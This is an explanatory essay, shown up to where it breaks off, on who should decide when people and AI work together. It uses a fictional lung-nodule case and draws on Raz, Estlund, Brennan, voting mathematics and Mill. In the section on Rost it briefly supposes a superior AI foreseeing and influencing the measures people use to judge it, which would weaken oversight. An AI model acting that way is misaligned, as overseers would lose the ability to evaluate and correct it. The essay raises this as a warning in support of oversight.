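# Who should decide when people and AI work together: those who know most or those affected

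## What it means to decide in joint work with AI

People increasingly make decisions with AI systems. A doctor reads a program's estimate of cancer risk before ordering a test, and a caseworker sees a score before ruling on a claim for benefits. In each case somebody has decision authority, which is the standing to make a choice that binds or directs other people. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether those who know best should rule, and economists study when a manager should leave a decision to a subordinate. AI systems change the question of who should decide because some of them now judge certain matters more accurately than the professionals who use them, while the harm from a bad choice falls on people who may have had no part in making it.

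### A patient, a doctor and a risk estimate

A CT scan after a fall shows a small solid nodule in a 58-year-old woman's right lung. Her doctor, a lung specialist, reviews the images and her history and estimates the chance of cancer at about 30 percent. The hospital's diagnostic AI estimates it at 12 percent from the same images and record. For the hospital's earlier patients, the AI's estimates were more accurate than the doctor's. The woman could have routine follow-up scans, an early repeat CT, a PET/CT scan (which shows how active the tissue is), a needle biopsy, or surgery to remove the nodule. The doctor favours the biopsy. The patient looks after a disabled husband and would rather wait, but she is not sure she should. Who should choose?

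The woman and her two percentages are fictional, but her predicament is common. According to *Pulmonary nodules*, a review from 2026, clinicians and guidelines often differ over these five options when a nodule carries an intermediate risk, and both excessive investigation and late diagnosis are dangers. The superior AI is also realistic, within limits. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, also from 2026, cites a systematic review in which AI estimated malignancy better than specialists and standard risk models did. The gains were 11.6 percent in sensitivity (the share of cancers that a test catches) and 7 to 14 percent in specificity (the share of harmless nodules that it clears). Most such studies use old scans, though, and the models can do worse at a new hospital.

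Doctors are often poor at estimating probabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) took five short cases that 553 clinicians had answered in a national survey and gave each one 100 times to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. In the breast cancer case, the correct chance of disease before any test was between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The median answer was 5 percent for clinicians and 1 percent for GPT-4. After a positive test, the correct range was 3 to 9 percent, and the median answers were 50 percent for clinicians and 8 percent for GPT-4. Across the cases, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results, but its results after positive tests were mixed. It did worst relative to the clinicians in a case whose wording suggested a urinary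 tract infection, because it missed what some clinicians noticed, that the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also reports overestimates, with 414 family physicians giving a median of 10 percent for a breast cancer case in which the evidence supported 0.2 percent.

A more recent study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), compared diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians in 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians gave diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the model. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis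 in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the physicians. By admission, the gap between o1 and the better physician had shrunk to under three percentage points. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the result may well understate what current systems can do.

Adam Rodman, an author of both studies, stressed in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model handled messy real-world data. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion on a diagnosis, and that nobody was managing a patient or deciding in real time. This matters for the woman with the nodule because her decision depends on more than a better diagnosis, and the study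 did not measure the other factors.

An advantage at one task does not always carry over to the next. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that on 102 routine chest scans, radiologists found 90.4 to 94.3 percent of the nodules and masses, while two commercial AI systems found 80.2 to 89.2 percent and raised more false alarms. The same patient might therefore do best if a human finds the nodule and a machine assesses it. In dentistry, humans can be better at the assessment too. The AI model in *Can Artificial Intelligence Match Human Expertise in Long‐Term Periodontal Prognosis?* overestimated how likely teeth were to survive, and its probabilities matched the outcomes less well than the dentists' did.

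This is why expertise needs a comparative definition. In *Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Viehoff (2016) defines a person as an expert for somebody else on a given matter if she judges it more reliably than he does, whether her reliability comes from training or just from better access to information. In this sense the AI is an expert for the doctor on the chance of cancer. The doctor is an expert for the patient on what a biopsy involves, and perhaps for the AI on anything missing from the written record, such as how short of breath the patient was on the stairs.

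### The three parties

The lung case involves two people in quite different positions, although arguments about AI and decisions often set a single "human" against "the machine".

The doctor is the operator, the person who works directly with the AI system. The patient is an affected person because the decision changes her interests, whether or not she takes part in making it. Her stake, meaning how much she stands to gain or lose depending on the option chosen, is far larger than anyone else's. If the biopsy goes badly she may spend a week in hospital, and if she waits and the nodule is cancer she may lose years of life. The doctor's own stake (his reputation, a possible lawsuit) is small beside hers. In many hospitals the doctor would place the order, although he has neither the best estimate nor the most to lose.

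If a hospital says that "a human always decides", a patient still doesn't know whether she is that human. She is at least at the hospital, whereas a family whose benefits depend on a caseworker and a risk score may never meet the caseworker and may not know that the score exists.

### The steps of a decision

A decision is more like a short process than the single act implied by asking who decides, and different parties can take different parts of it. The table divides the lung case into eight steps and shows one of many possible ways to allocate them.

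| Step | In the lung case | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Live as long as possible, or stay well enough this year to care for her husband | The patient |
| List the options | Follow-up scans, early CT, PET/CT, biopsy, surgery | A guideline committee, the doctor or the AI |
| Estimate outcomes | Chance of cancer; chance that a biopsy injures the lung | The AI, with corrections from the doctor |
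| Weigh outcomes | Months of worry against the danger of a late diagnosis | The patient, or the doctor on her behalf |
| Choose | Biopsy now, or wait | The patient, the doctor, or both together |
| Carry out | Insert the needle | A radiologist |
| Stop or reverse | Cancel the biopsy; give up waiting and operate | Any of them, and also a nurse who sees a problem |
| Answer for the result | Explain what happened, compensate for harm | The doctor, the hospital or the AI's manufacturer |

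A calculation can combine the estimates and the weights, but the same person need not supply both.

Organisations have long split decisions in this way. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that organisations separate proposing decisions and carrying them out from approving them and monitoring the results. Organisations also separate deciding from bearing the risk. In a listed company, managers run the business, a board supervises them, and shareholders, who do neither, bear the losses. The patient resembles a shareholder in that she bears the risk of plans that other people draw up. But unlike a shareholder, who can invest in many companies, she cannot spread the risk to her lungs.

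Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, divide up research work in a similar way. Their "9A" framework, named after nine concepts that begin with the letter A, records separately which activities a project requires, who performs them and who has authority over the choices that follow. Authority applies to particular actions, so one participant may be allowed to propose, another to approve and another to stop the work. In Co-Scientist, one of the systems they examine, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test by experiment. In AutoResearchClaw, another of their examples, AI agents work through the stages of a project on their own until they reach a checkpoint, where a human decides whether the work continues. It is hard to tell from a job title what authority a participant has. For example, an AI agent with the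 role of critic may find a serious flaw but have no power to stop the work.

How freely someone can hand over a step depends partly on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility and subjectivity among the relevant features. Irreversible actions call for tighter control than drafts and suggestions do, and a human usually has to supply the standard when success is a matter of preference. The five options in the lung case differ sharply in reversibility, since an extra scan leaves every other option open while surgery permanently removes a piece of lung.

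Final say is narrower than decision authority. It is the power to accept, change or reject a proposal before it takes effect, whoever made it. A decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is an override, as when the AI recommends follow-up scans and the doctor orders a biopsy instead. Even final say can be divided. The patient has more power to block an option than to bring one about. Her refusal of the biopsy binds the doctor, but she normally cannot oblige a surgeon to operate against his judgment.

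### Formal and real authority

A right to decide does not guarantee control over what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. They note that shareholders formally stand above the board of directors but have limited control over it. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

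Aghion and Tirole explain real authority by who has information. A superior who knows the facts can overrule a subordinate whenever she prefers another course. A superior who knows little does better to approve the subordinate's proposal, provided that their aims are not too far apart, because she might pick something worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could still refuse. Overload and urgency make this more likely, since they leave her less time to find things out. Aghion and Tirole turned this into a formal model of when to delegate, but the distinction between the right to decide and real authority is useful without the mathematics.

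In the hospital, the distinction between formal and real authority applies to both the doctor and the patient. Suppose the doctor has forty scans to review before lunch and no way to check how the AI arrived at 12 percent. He has formal authority over the biopsy order but may approve whatever appears on the screen. The patient also has formal authority, because the biopsy legally requires her signed consent. But if all she knows about the nodule is what the doctor told her in ten minutes, most of the real authority is his, or the AI's through him.

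### Control over options and evidence

A party can also steer a decision without the right to approve it. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decider can shape the outcome.

Suppose the AI's report lists biopsy and surgery under "recommended next steps" and leaves follow-up scans to a second page. The doctor reads only the first page. He tells the patient that the scan has shown something suspicious and that he would like to take a sample, but he doesn't mention the 12 percent or the possibility of waiting. She agrees. Nobody has lied to her, and she had the final say, but she was offered only one option. The people who designed the report had already influenced her decision when they chose what went on the first page.

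In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority also chooses which of its findings to pass on. A human subordinate may withhold a finding because he wants a different result. With software, a default setting or a cramped screen can have the same effect without anyone intending it, which makes the filtering harder to notice.

Zheng and colleagues set conditions for an approval to be more than a formality. The person who approves must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override the recommendation or send it to someone else. Their framework is conceptual, and they acknowledge that the relationships it proposes have not yet been tested in real scientific settings, but the conditions are easy to apply to the lung case. The doctor with forty scans does not meet the first condition, and neither does the patient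 unless somebody shows her the estimate and the full list of options.

### Two simple answers

One answer is that whoever knows most should decide. Viehoff develops the argument for this answer carefully in order to find its limits. He bases it on how an expert's authority benefits the person who follows it, not on respect or reward for experts. People have reason to act as well as they can on the standards that apply to them, and to use permissible means of doing so. One such means is following someone who judges more reliably. A person who does this will more often do what she in fact has reason to do, or will do equally well with less time and effort. She therefore has reason to set aside her own competing judgment, even when the expert seems wrong to her, because the expert cannot correct her mistakes if she listens only when she already agrees. In the nodule case, the argument appeals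 to the patient's own interest. If a better judge would more often pick the treatment that is good for her, she loses something by insisting on her own choice.

Viehoff separates this from a related claim about offices. A hospital might need one person or system to direct treatment just so that staff can coordinate. Their duty to follow directions would then come from the role, and expertise would matter only as the best reason to choose one candidate over another to fill it.

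The other answer is that whoever is affected should decide, which for a biopsy means the patient. If the choice turns out badly, the doctor will regret it and the manufacturer may adjust its software, but the patient has to live with the damage. Power to impose losses on someone else needs a justification that power over one's own life does not. The patient also has the strongest motive to take care, for example by asking for a second scan or reading the leaflet twice. Aghion and Tirole hold that formal authority should depend partly on the parties' stakes, and they see a benefit in delegating decisions that matter more to the subordinate than to the superior.

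Her lack of medical knowledge is a weaker objection than it looks, because others can share their knowledge with her. The doctor can tell her the AI's 12 percent figure and explain what it means, but she cannot pass her stake in the decision to the doctor, because she is the one who is ill. On this view, experts owe her their best information, and she may follow it, question it or decide against it. Her husband depends on her care, so he has a stake too and, by the same reasoning, some claim to a say, though a smaller one than hers.

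## Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

Viehoff develops the argument for following a better judge in order to find its limits. The argument draws on an older theory, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Raz called it the service conception of authority because it holds that an authority has to serve the people who follow it.

An authority's directives bind people if two conditions hold. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the directives than by relying on their own judgment. The second, the independence condition, is that acting well on the matter is more important than deciding it for themselves.

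The doctor satisfies the normal justification thesis if the woman with the lung nodule would choose better by following him than by reading about nodules at home. It is harder to tell whether he meets the independence condition. Viehoff mentions romance as an area where acting on one's own judgment can matter more than getting the answer right. Even if a program predicted happy marriages better than she could, most people would want her to choose her own husband. They would probably disagree about whether deciding on a biopsy is more like choosing a husband or choosing an antibiotic.

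In Raz's theory, a binding directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, instead of being added to them. Himma criticises the theory in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, a title that sums up a common reaction to it. But the replacement has a rationale. Suppose that a doctor picks the better of two treatments 90 percent of the time, that the patient does so 60 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 42 percent of cases, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those. If the patient overrules the doctor whenever they disagree, her accuracy falls from 90 percent to 60 percent. She gains from overruling the doctor only if she can tell in which disagreements the doctor is wrong.

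Authority of this kind can be quite narrow. Viehoff imagines a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. She ought to follow his orders because he gave them, even though he may be no better than she is at judging whether she has a duty to save a life. His orders bind her only because she already has that duty. An AI system that guides a treatment could have the same conditional authority once somebody has settled what the treatment is for. Governments usually claim broader authority, since a law applies to people whether or not they share its aim.

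### How much weight a better judge should get

Raz's argument is about following one authority. A related piece of mathematics covers groups, and it gives a precise answer to how much more the opinion of a better judge should count. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered people who want the same thing but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. When the group has two options, its best rule is a weighted vote. A member who picks the better option with probability p gets the weight

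w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule is best if the members judge independently, both options are equally likely to be right at the outset, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, proved the same result.

If a judge's accuracy is p, the odds that the judge is right are p / (1 − p). An AI with an accuracy of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, and a human with an accuracy of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the group can give each judge a weight equal to the natural logarithm of their odds and add up the weights on each side. The AI's weight is 2.94 and each human's is 1.39. The table shows the result when the AI gives one answer and all the humans give the other.

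| Humans who disagree with the AI | Weight of the AI | Combined weight of the humans | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.94 | 1.39 | 83% |
| Two | 2.94 | 2.77 | 54% |
| Three | 2.94 | 4.16 | 23% |

In a group of one AI and two humans, the AI therefore decides every vote, and the group is right 95 percent of the time, the same as the AI alone. If all three had equal votes, the group would do slightly worse, at 94.4 percent. Under the original weighting, adding a third human lets the humans overrule the AI when they are unanimous, which raises the group's accuracy to 96.8 percent. People who are each much less accurate than the AI can still make the group more accurate than the AI alone, if there are enough of them and they make different mistakes.

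The proviso about different mistakes is hard to meet. Suppose the three humans learned to read scans from the same teacher and always go wrong on the same scans. Their three votes then carry no more information than one, and when they disagree with the AI, the AI is right 83 percent of the time instead of 23 percent. Likewise, five copies of one model, each with an accuracy of 0.95, would deserve a combined weight of 14.7 if their errors were independent, but only 2.94 if they all fail on the same cases. An AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat the doctors' mistakes, and a doctor who reads the AI's estimate before forming his own is no longer an independent judge. Shapley and Grofman also examined judgments that depend on one another, and *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule for the case of total interdependence.

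If one answer is much more likely than the other to begin with, the group has to count that too. For a disease that one patient in a hundred has, the starting odds contribute a weight of −4.60, which outweighs the AI's 2.94. A random patient in whom this AI reports the disease has only about a 16 percent chance of having it. In the survey that Rodman and colleagues used, many clinicians made the mistake of ignoring the starting odds.

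The formula also requires voters to share a goal. If the doctor wants his patient to live as long as possible and she wants a good year at home, no single number measures how often he picks "the better option". He might be right 80 percent of the time by his standard but 50 percent by hers, and at 50 percent his vote would have a weight of zero. The formula weights votes only by accuracy, whereas some other voting rules give more weight to people with more at stake.

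### Believing an expert and obeying one

Believing an expert and obeying her need different justifications. To believe her is to let her judgment change one's view of the facts, while to obey her is to do what she directs because she directs it, even if one's view has not changed. A patient who believes an AI's estimate that her risk of cancer is 12 percent can still choose the biopsy because she could not sleep with that risk, and in doing so she obeys nobody. A junior doctor who carries out a consultant's order that he thinks is mistaken obeys without believing. Good evidence that an AI is accurate is first of all a reason to believe it.

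Lange (2025), writing about belief in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning that they are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. A user could respond to such a system by applying Raz's idea of replacement. She would drop her own reasons for and against a diagnosis and adopt the AI's verdict, since mixing in a weaker judge's opinion tends to lower accuracy.

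Lange rejects this, arguing that some features of AI make an old problem worse. Because the system usually does well, a user may wrongly assume that it has already accounted for her own observations. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their knowledge, but many AI systems give no such warning. A system may also give a verdict without reasons, and a doctor who gives up his own reasoning for that verdict has no way to notice an error.

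He proposes that users treat an AI's output as one strong reason among others. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system probably did not use.

In the nodule case, the doctor's estimate of 30 percent does not by itself justify refusing to defer to the AI. His past estimates at this hospital were less accurate than the AI's, so he is not a comparably reliable authority. He would have good reason not to defer if he had seen the patient struggle for breath on the stairs, or if the developers had tested the system only on smokers and she had never smoked.

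In practice, Lange's rule is closer to replacement than his description suggests, because a user who finds none of the four problems adopts the AI's answer. The voting formula still gives him some support. If a group gives every independent judgment its correct weight, an extra judgment can never make the group less accurate, so in theory the user loses no accuracy by counting her own reasons too. But she may give them too much weight. Whether people should replace their reasons or add to them therefore depends largely on how well they know their own reliability.

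Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his standard for an epistemic authority. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation.

### Experts and bosses

An AI or a doctor might pass every test of whether to believe them, but David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, denies that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule. He set out his view in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics and that economists and college graduates should have more votes.

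Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of these answers than others do. He rejects the inference from greater knowledge to power over people who know less, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. To show that the inference is missing a premise, he supposes that whoever is right about the law may enforce it. Catholics would then have a right to rule everybody else if Catholicism were true, and we would have to settle whether it is true to find out whether they had that right. He thinks that this cannot be correct, and that replacing Catholics with economists does not improve the argument.

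In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund adds that there can be legitimate bosses, but "because I know best" is not enough to make somebody one. A generally acceptable claim to expertise would be enough, meaning one that nobody could object to from any reasonable point of view, including the many that are mistaken. He believes that economists and graduates fail this test. Education may well improve political judgment, but the educated also differ from other people in race, class and religion, which could distort their moral views. Caplan had controlled for these factors in his research, but Estlund replies that a reasonable citizen could still worry about some factor that nobody has thought of. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two objections as standard in democratic theory: reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, and the experts may be biased without knowing it.

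In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan replied to Estlund that "because I know best" sounds much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's acceptability test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. If popularity does not decide which views are reasonable, he argued, then many of the public's economic views are not reasonable. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would no longer let it rule.

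In Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn't Presuppose Democracy* (2006), Estlund replies that the test is whether reasonable people could accept a claim, not whether they have accepted it or how many would. If the claim that economists have superior wisdom had passed, he says, democracy would have lost, and economists would have been entitled to rule within limits. This answers the charge of circularity but leaves Caplan's other question open. The test's result depends on which views count as reasonable, and Estlund himself says that defining them would take more work.

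He does think the quality of decisions matters. In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he suggests that many people who think and talk together can do better than chance, and that a society can rely on this without ranking its citizens by who knows and who doesn't.

The test gives a different result in a hospital than in an election. Hardly any reasonable person would deny that a lung specialist knows more about lungs than his patient does, and an AI's record of correct diagnoses could become just as hard to dispute. Here the limits that Estlund mentions matter more than the test. Even a nutritionist who knows beyond doubt which diet would be good for someone has no right to force him to eat it.

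### Keeping power from the incompetent

Jason Brennan, the philosopher who uses the example of the nutritionist, nonetheless thinks that knowledge should affect who holds power. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) starts from incompetence rather than expertise, with an "anti-authority tenet" that people who are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics should not have authority over others. He explained in a comment on the economics blog Econlib (2011) that this takes power away from some people without giving it to anyone, so it does not turn experts into bosses. Caplan, in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* on Bet On It, found this answer to Estlund clearer and more convincing than his own.

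Brennan's main analogy is a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. Enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if the defendant happened to be guilty, because the jury exposed him to a serious risk that he could not escape. It would still be unjust if the same jury had judged all its other cases well. Brennan concludes that every high-stakes decision that some people force on others must be made competently by competent people. He applies this to officials and voters, and recommends restricting the vote, perhaps with an exam.

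Brennan's principle counts against some ways of using AI. A hospital violates it by using a system on a kind of patient the system was never tested on, however accurate it is on average, and a caseworker violates it by approving a refusal of benefits without reading the file. A mistake by a well-tested system does not violate the principle, which concerns how a decision is made, not whether it is right. The principle also doesn't restrict the patient's choice about her own biopsy. Brennan holds that we have basic rights to decide for ourselves but none to decide for others, and her ignorance of medicine puts mainly herself at risk.

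Brennan's proposal avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but he admits that somebody has to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters, and that reasonable people will dispute where it goes. For example, a voter who knows nothing about the candidates but follows a well-informed sister may vote well and still fail the exam. Brennan therefore concedes that a restricted vote may also be unjust, and argues only that it is less unjust than a vote for everyone.

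Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, doubts that this disagreement is as damaging as Estlund believes. Educated voters may have biases that nobody has discovered, but so may the electorate as a whole, and past majorities have had them. Since a society needs some voting rule, an objection that applies to every rule is not a reason to reject one of them. He adds that rule by those who know need not mean rule by a small elite over everything. Judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more on schools, so that each group had more weight on some issues and less on others. This milder form is the closest political parallel to a team in which the AI gets most of the weight on one estimate and none on the next.

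Lippert-Rasmussen then gives his own reason why the person who knows best should not always decide. How a group decides can change which outcomes it can reach, because people often put more effort into a plan they helped choose. Suppose an AI's treatment plan works for 90 percent of the patients who follow it, but only 60 percent do. A plan the patients choose themselves works for 80 percent of those who follow it, and 90 percent do. If neither plan helps those who abandon it, the AI's plan helps 54 percent of all patients and the patients' own plan helps 72 percent. As he says, the argument is modest, because it depends on how people behave. If patients followed both plans equally well, the AI's plan would help more of them.

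Experts may also lack knowledge that only other people have. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, reports María Pía Méndez's objection that a well-informed but homogeneous group of rulers would have no reliable way to know the preferences of less informed citizens. Gibbons was replying to her, so the point is contested, but clinicians clearly face a similar problem, since a CT scan doesn't show that the patient has a disabled husband at home.

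### Telling who the expert is

Viehoff criticizes the case for expert rule from within Raz's own kind of argument. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for a person's unreliable judgment, but it cannot do this if she is equally unreliable at identifying the expert. He concludes that an expert has authority over her only if she can identify the expert, and what the expert directs, more reliably than she can judge the matter itself, by a margin large enough to offset the expert's own mistakes.

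Suppose a patient would choose well 70 percent of the time on her own and an expert would do so 90 percent of the time. If the wrong adviser would always lead her astray, she must pick the expert more than 78 percent of the time for following advice to improve her odds. If the wrong adviser is right half the time, she must pick the expert more than 50 percent of the time. The more dangerous bad advice is, the more reliably she must be able to identify the expert.

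People can often recognise expertise they don't have. Someone who can't make a shoe can tell whether it fits, and patients who disagree about medicine can still see that one doctor cures more people than her colleagues. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different because we can check a person's moral judgments only by comparing them with our own considered view. Citizens with different moral views will therefore recognise different experts. But laws need one authority that binds nearly everyone, and they have to settle moral questions as well as technical ones. He concludes that expertise cannot justify a general duty to obey a government. His argument relies on the moral disagreement in actual societies, and he acknowledges that it would lose force if that disagreement disappeared.

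A person might instead follow some outward sign that happens to go with expertise, as a child obeys its parents without asking whether they are good judges. Viehoff thinks this is too risky in politics. Because the sign brings power, others have an incentive to acquire it without the expertise, and followers who do not know why the sign mattered cannot tell when it no longer indicates expertise. The same could easily happen with AI. A confident tone and a well-organised explanation used to be fairly good signs that a person knew the subject, but a language model can produce both even when its answer is wrong.

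None of this rules out preferring competent people for positions of authority. Viehoff distinguishes a reason to appoint experts from a duty to obey them. People who already follow whoever holds a certain post are better off if the more reliable candidate gets it, even if only those making the appointment could tell which candidate that was. The appointers should allow for the chance that they are poor judges of reliability, and they should be more cautious the longer the appointment lasts, because the problems the post-holder faces may change. Viehoff does not think that experts have a right to such posts, and he thinks reliability must be weighed against other values, including deciding as equals.

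### Which AI systems have a record that people can check

A hospital can check the AI's estimates of the chance that a nodule is cancer. Surgeons remove some nodules and pathologists examine them, while others stay the same size on scans for years, and the hospital can compare these results with the AI's predictions. The patient cannot make this comparison herself and would have to trust the hospital's account of it, so her position is much like that of people who cannot judge the candidates for a post. The record gives the hospital a good reason to use the AI to estimate risk, and it gives the patient a good reason to believe the estimate if she has grounds to trust the hospital. It does not give her a duty to have the needle put in, because the hospital can coordinate its staff without anybody having authority over her choice.

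Records are much harder to check when a decision prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right. If a caseworker follows an AI's advice and refuses a family benefits, nobody will ever see how the family would have done with the money. Other questions can't be settled by any result. For example, no later scan will show whether months of worry were worth a smaller risk of surgery. If an AI agreed with most people on such questions, its record would not show that it was right.

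Sometimes the obstacle is commercial. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its developer treated its workings as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the program in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. He notes that later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers who had a little information. But he thinks more accurate predictions would not have given it the right to decide who goes to prison, which applies Estlund's point to sentencing.

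Rost is mainly interested in an extreme case that does not yet exist, an AI that far surpasses every human and institution and holds a limited role in government. He finds Raz's theory the most promising way to justify such a role, because people would only have to assess the AI's record, not understand its reasoning. But they would have to assess it independently, and he sees two difficulties with this. The AI's actions could change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and the AI could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it.

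He compares this with a central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a replacement. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, the other checks still work. With a vastly superior AI, Rost argues, the checks would all weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI's performance themselves. He believes better institutions could handle some of the problems, for instance by setting enforceable limits on the AI's mandate. Two other problems would need new political theory to explain how to justify a decision to people who could not follow the reasons for it, and how people could be free under a power they could not contest.

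These conclusions depend on how Rost defines the case. He accepts that if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden, and researchers found ways to translate it, much of the difficulty about justification would become an engineering problem. He also considers the objection that a ruler of this kind is bound to fail standards from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions pass some of the same standards and fail others. The argument is strongest as a warning about oversight, which also applies when the gap between the AI's understanding and ours is smaller. If a hospital can no longer tell a good estimate from a bad one without asking the AI, it can no longer justify relying on the AI.

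Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. The mathematics of voting gives a reason for caution about the second measure, because systems that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be little better evidence than one system's answer.

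## Whether being affected gives a right to decide

A good record gives people a reason to believe an AI's estimates. Affected people's claim to a say rests instead on what the decision does to them. Two decisions arise at the hospital where the AI put the woman's risk of cancer at 12 percent. One is whether she should have a biopsy, and the other is how high the risk must be before the AI recommends a biopsy to any patient. If the hospital sets the threshold at 10 percent instead of 20, doctors will find some cancers earlier, but more people with harmless nodules will have unnecessary biopsies.

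Both decisions affect the patient, but her decision about the biopsy applies only to her, while the threshold applies to every patient. If each patient had a veto, the hospital could never set a threshold. Her claim to decide about the biopsy rests on self-determination, the right to run her own life. Any claim she has over the threshold is to share in a decision made for all patients.

### Deciding about one's own life

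John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of self-determination in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may force a person to act against her will only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is not a sufficient reason, although other people may warn her, argue with her or plead with her.

One of Mill's examples is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger of collapse, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. On this view, the AI's 12 percent is a warning, and neither it nor a figure of 60 percent would entitle the doctor to stop the patient from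 waiting.

Mill had two reasons for leaving such choices to the individual, and AI affects them differently. The first is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This is a claim about expertise, and it would weaken if a program could predict better than the patient which choice she would later be glad of. The second is that a person's own way of arranging her life is best partly because it is her own, and more accurate predictions would not weaken that reason.

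Medicine applies the same idea through informed consent. The doctor has to explain what a procedure involves, its main risks and the alternatives. If the patient understands this and nobody is pressuring her, she may refuse, even if her choice is unwise. Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, wrote in 1914 that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body.

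This right does not depend on who has the most at stake. If the woman's brother needed one of her kidneys to survive, he would stand to lose far more than she would, but she could still refuse to give it.

### A share in decisions that affect many people

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that everyone must approve what touches everyone alike. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with its modern use, thought it was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include. He also saw that it could have odd results. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people in his country should be able to vote in United States elections because American politics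 affected them so much.

It is sometimes reasonable to give people a say because a decision affects them. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* describes the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built on its south coast, just across the water from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament chose the site, and Sweden controlled the plant's maintenance rules and its eventual closure. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres, so the Danes would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident, but they had hardly any democratic influence over the plant. This arrangement is acceptable under a principle that gives a say only to people inside a country's borders.

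Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base the principle on autonomy. People should author their own lives, and when a decision is unavoidably collective, they should at least co-author it. The claim to a share in the decision therefore has the same basis as a patient's claim to refuse a biopsy, although a co-author can be overruled and the patient cannot.

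### Power in proportion to stakes

The principle leaves open how much influence each person should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. These stakes include everything that makes a life go well, not just money, but feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake in it.

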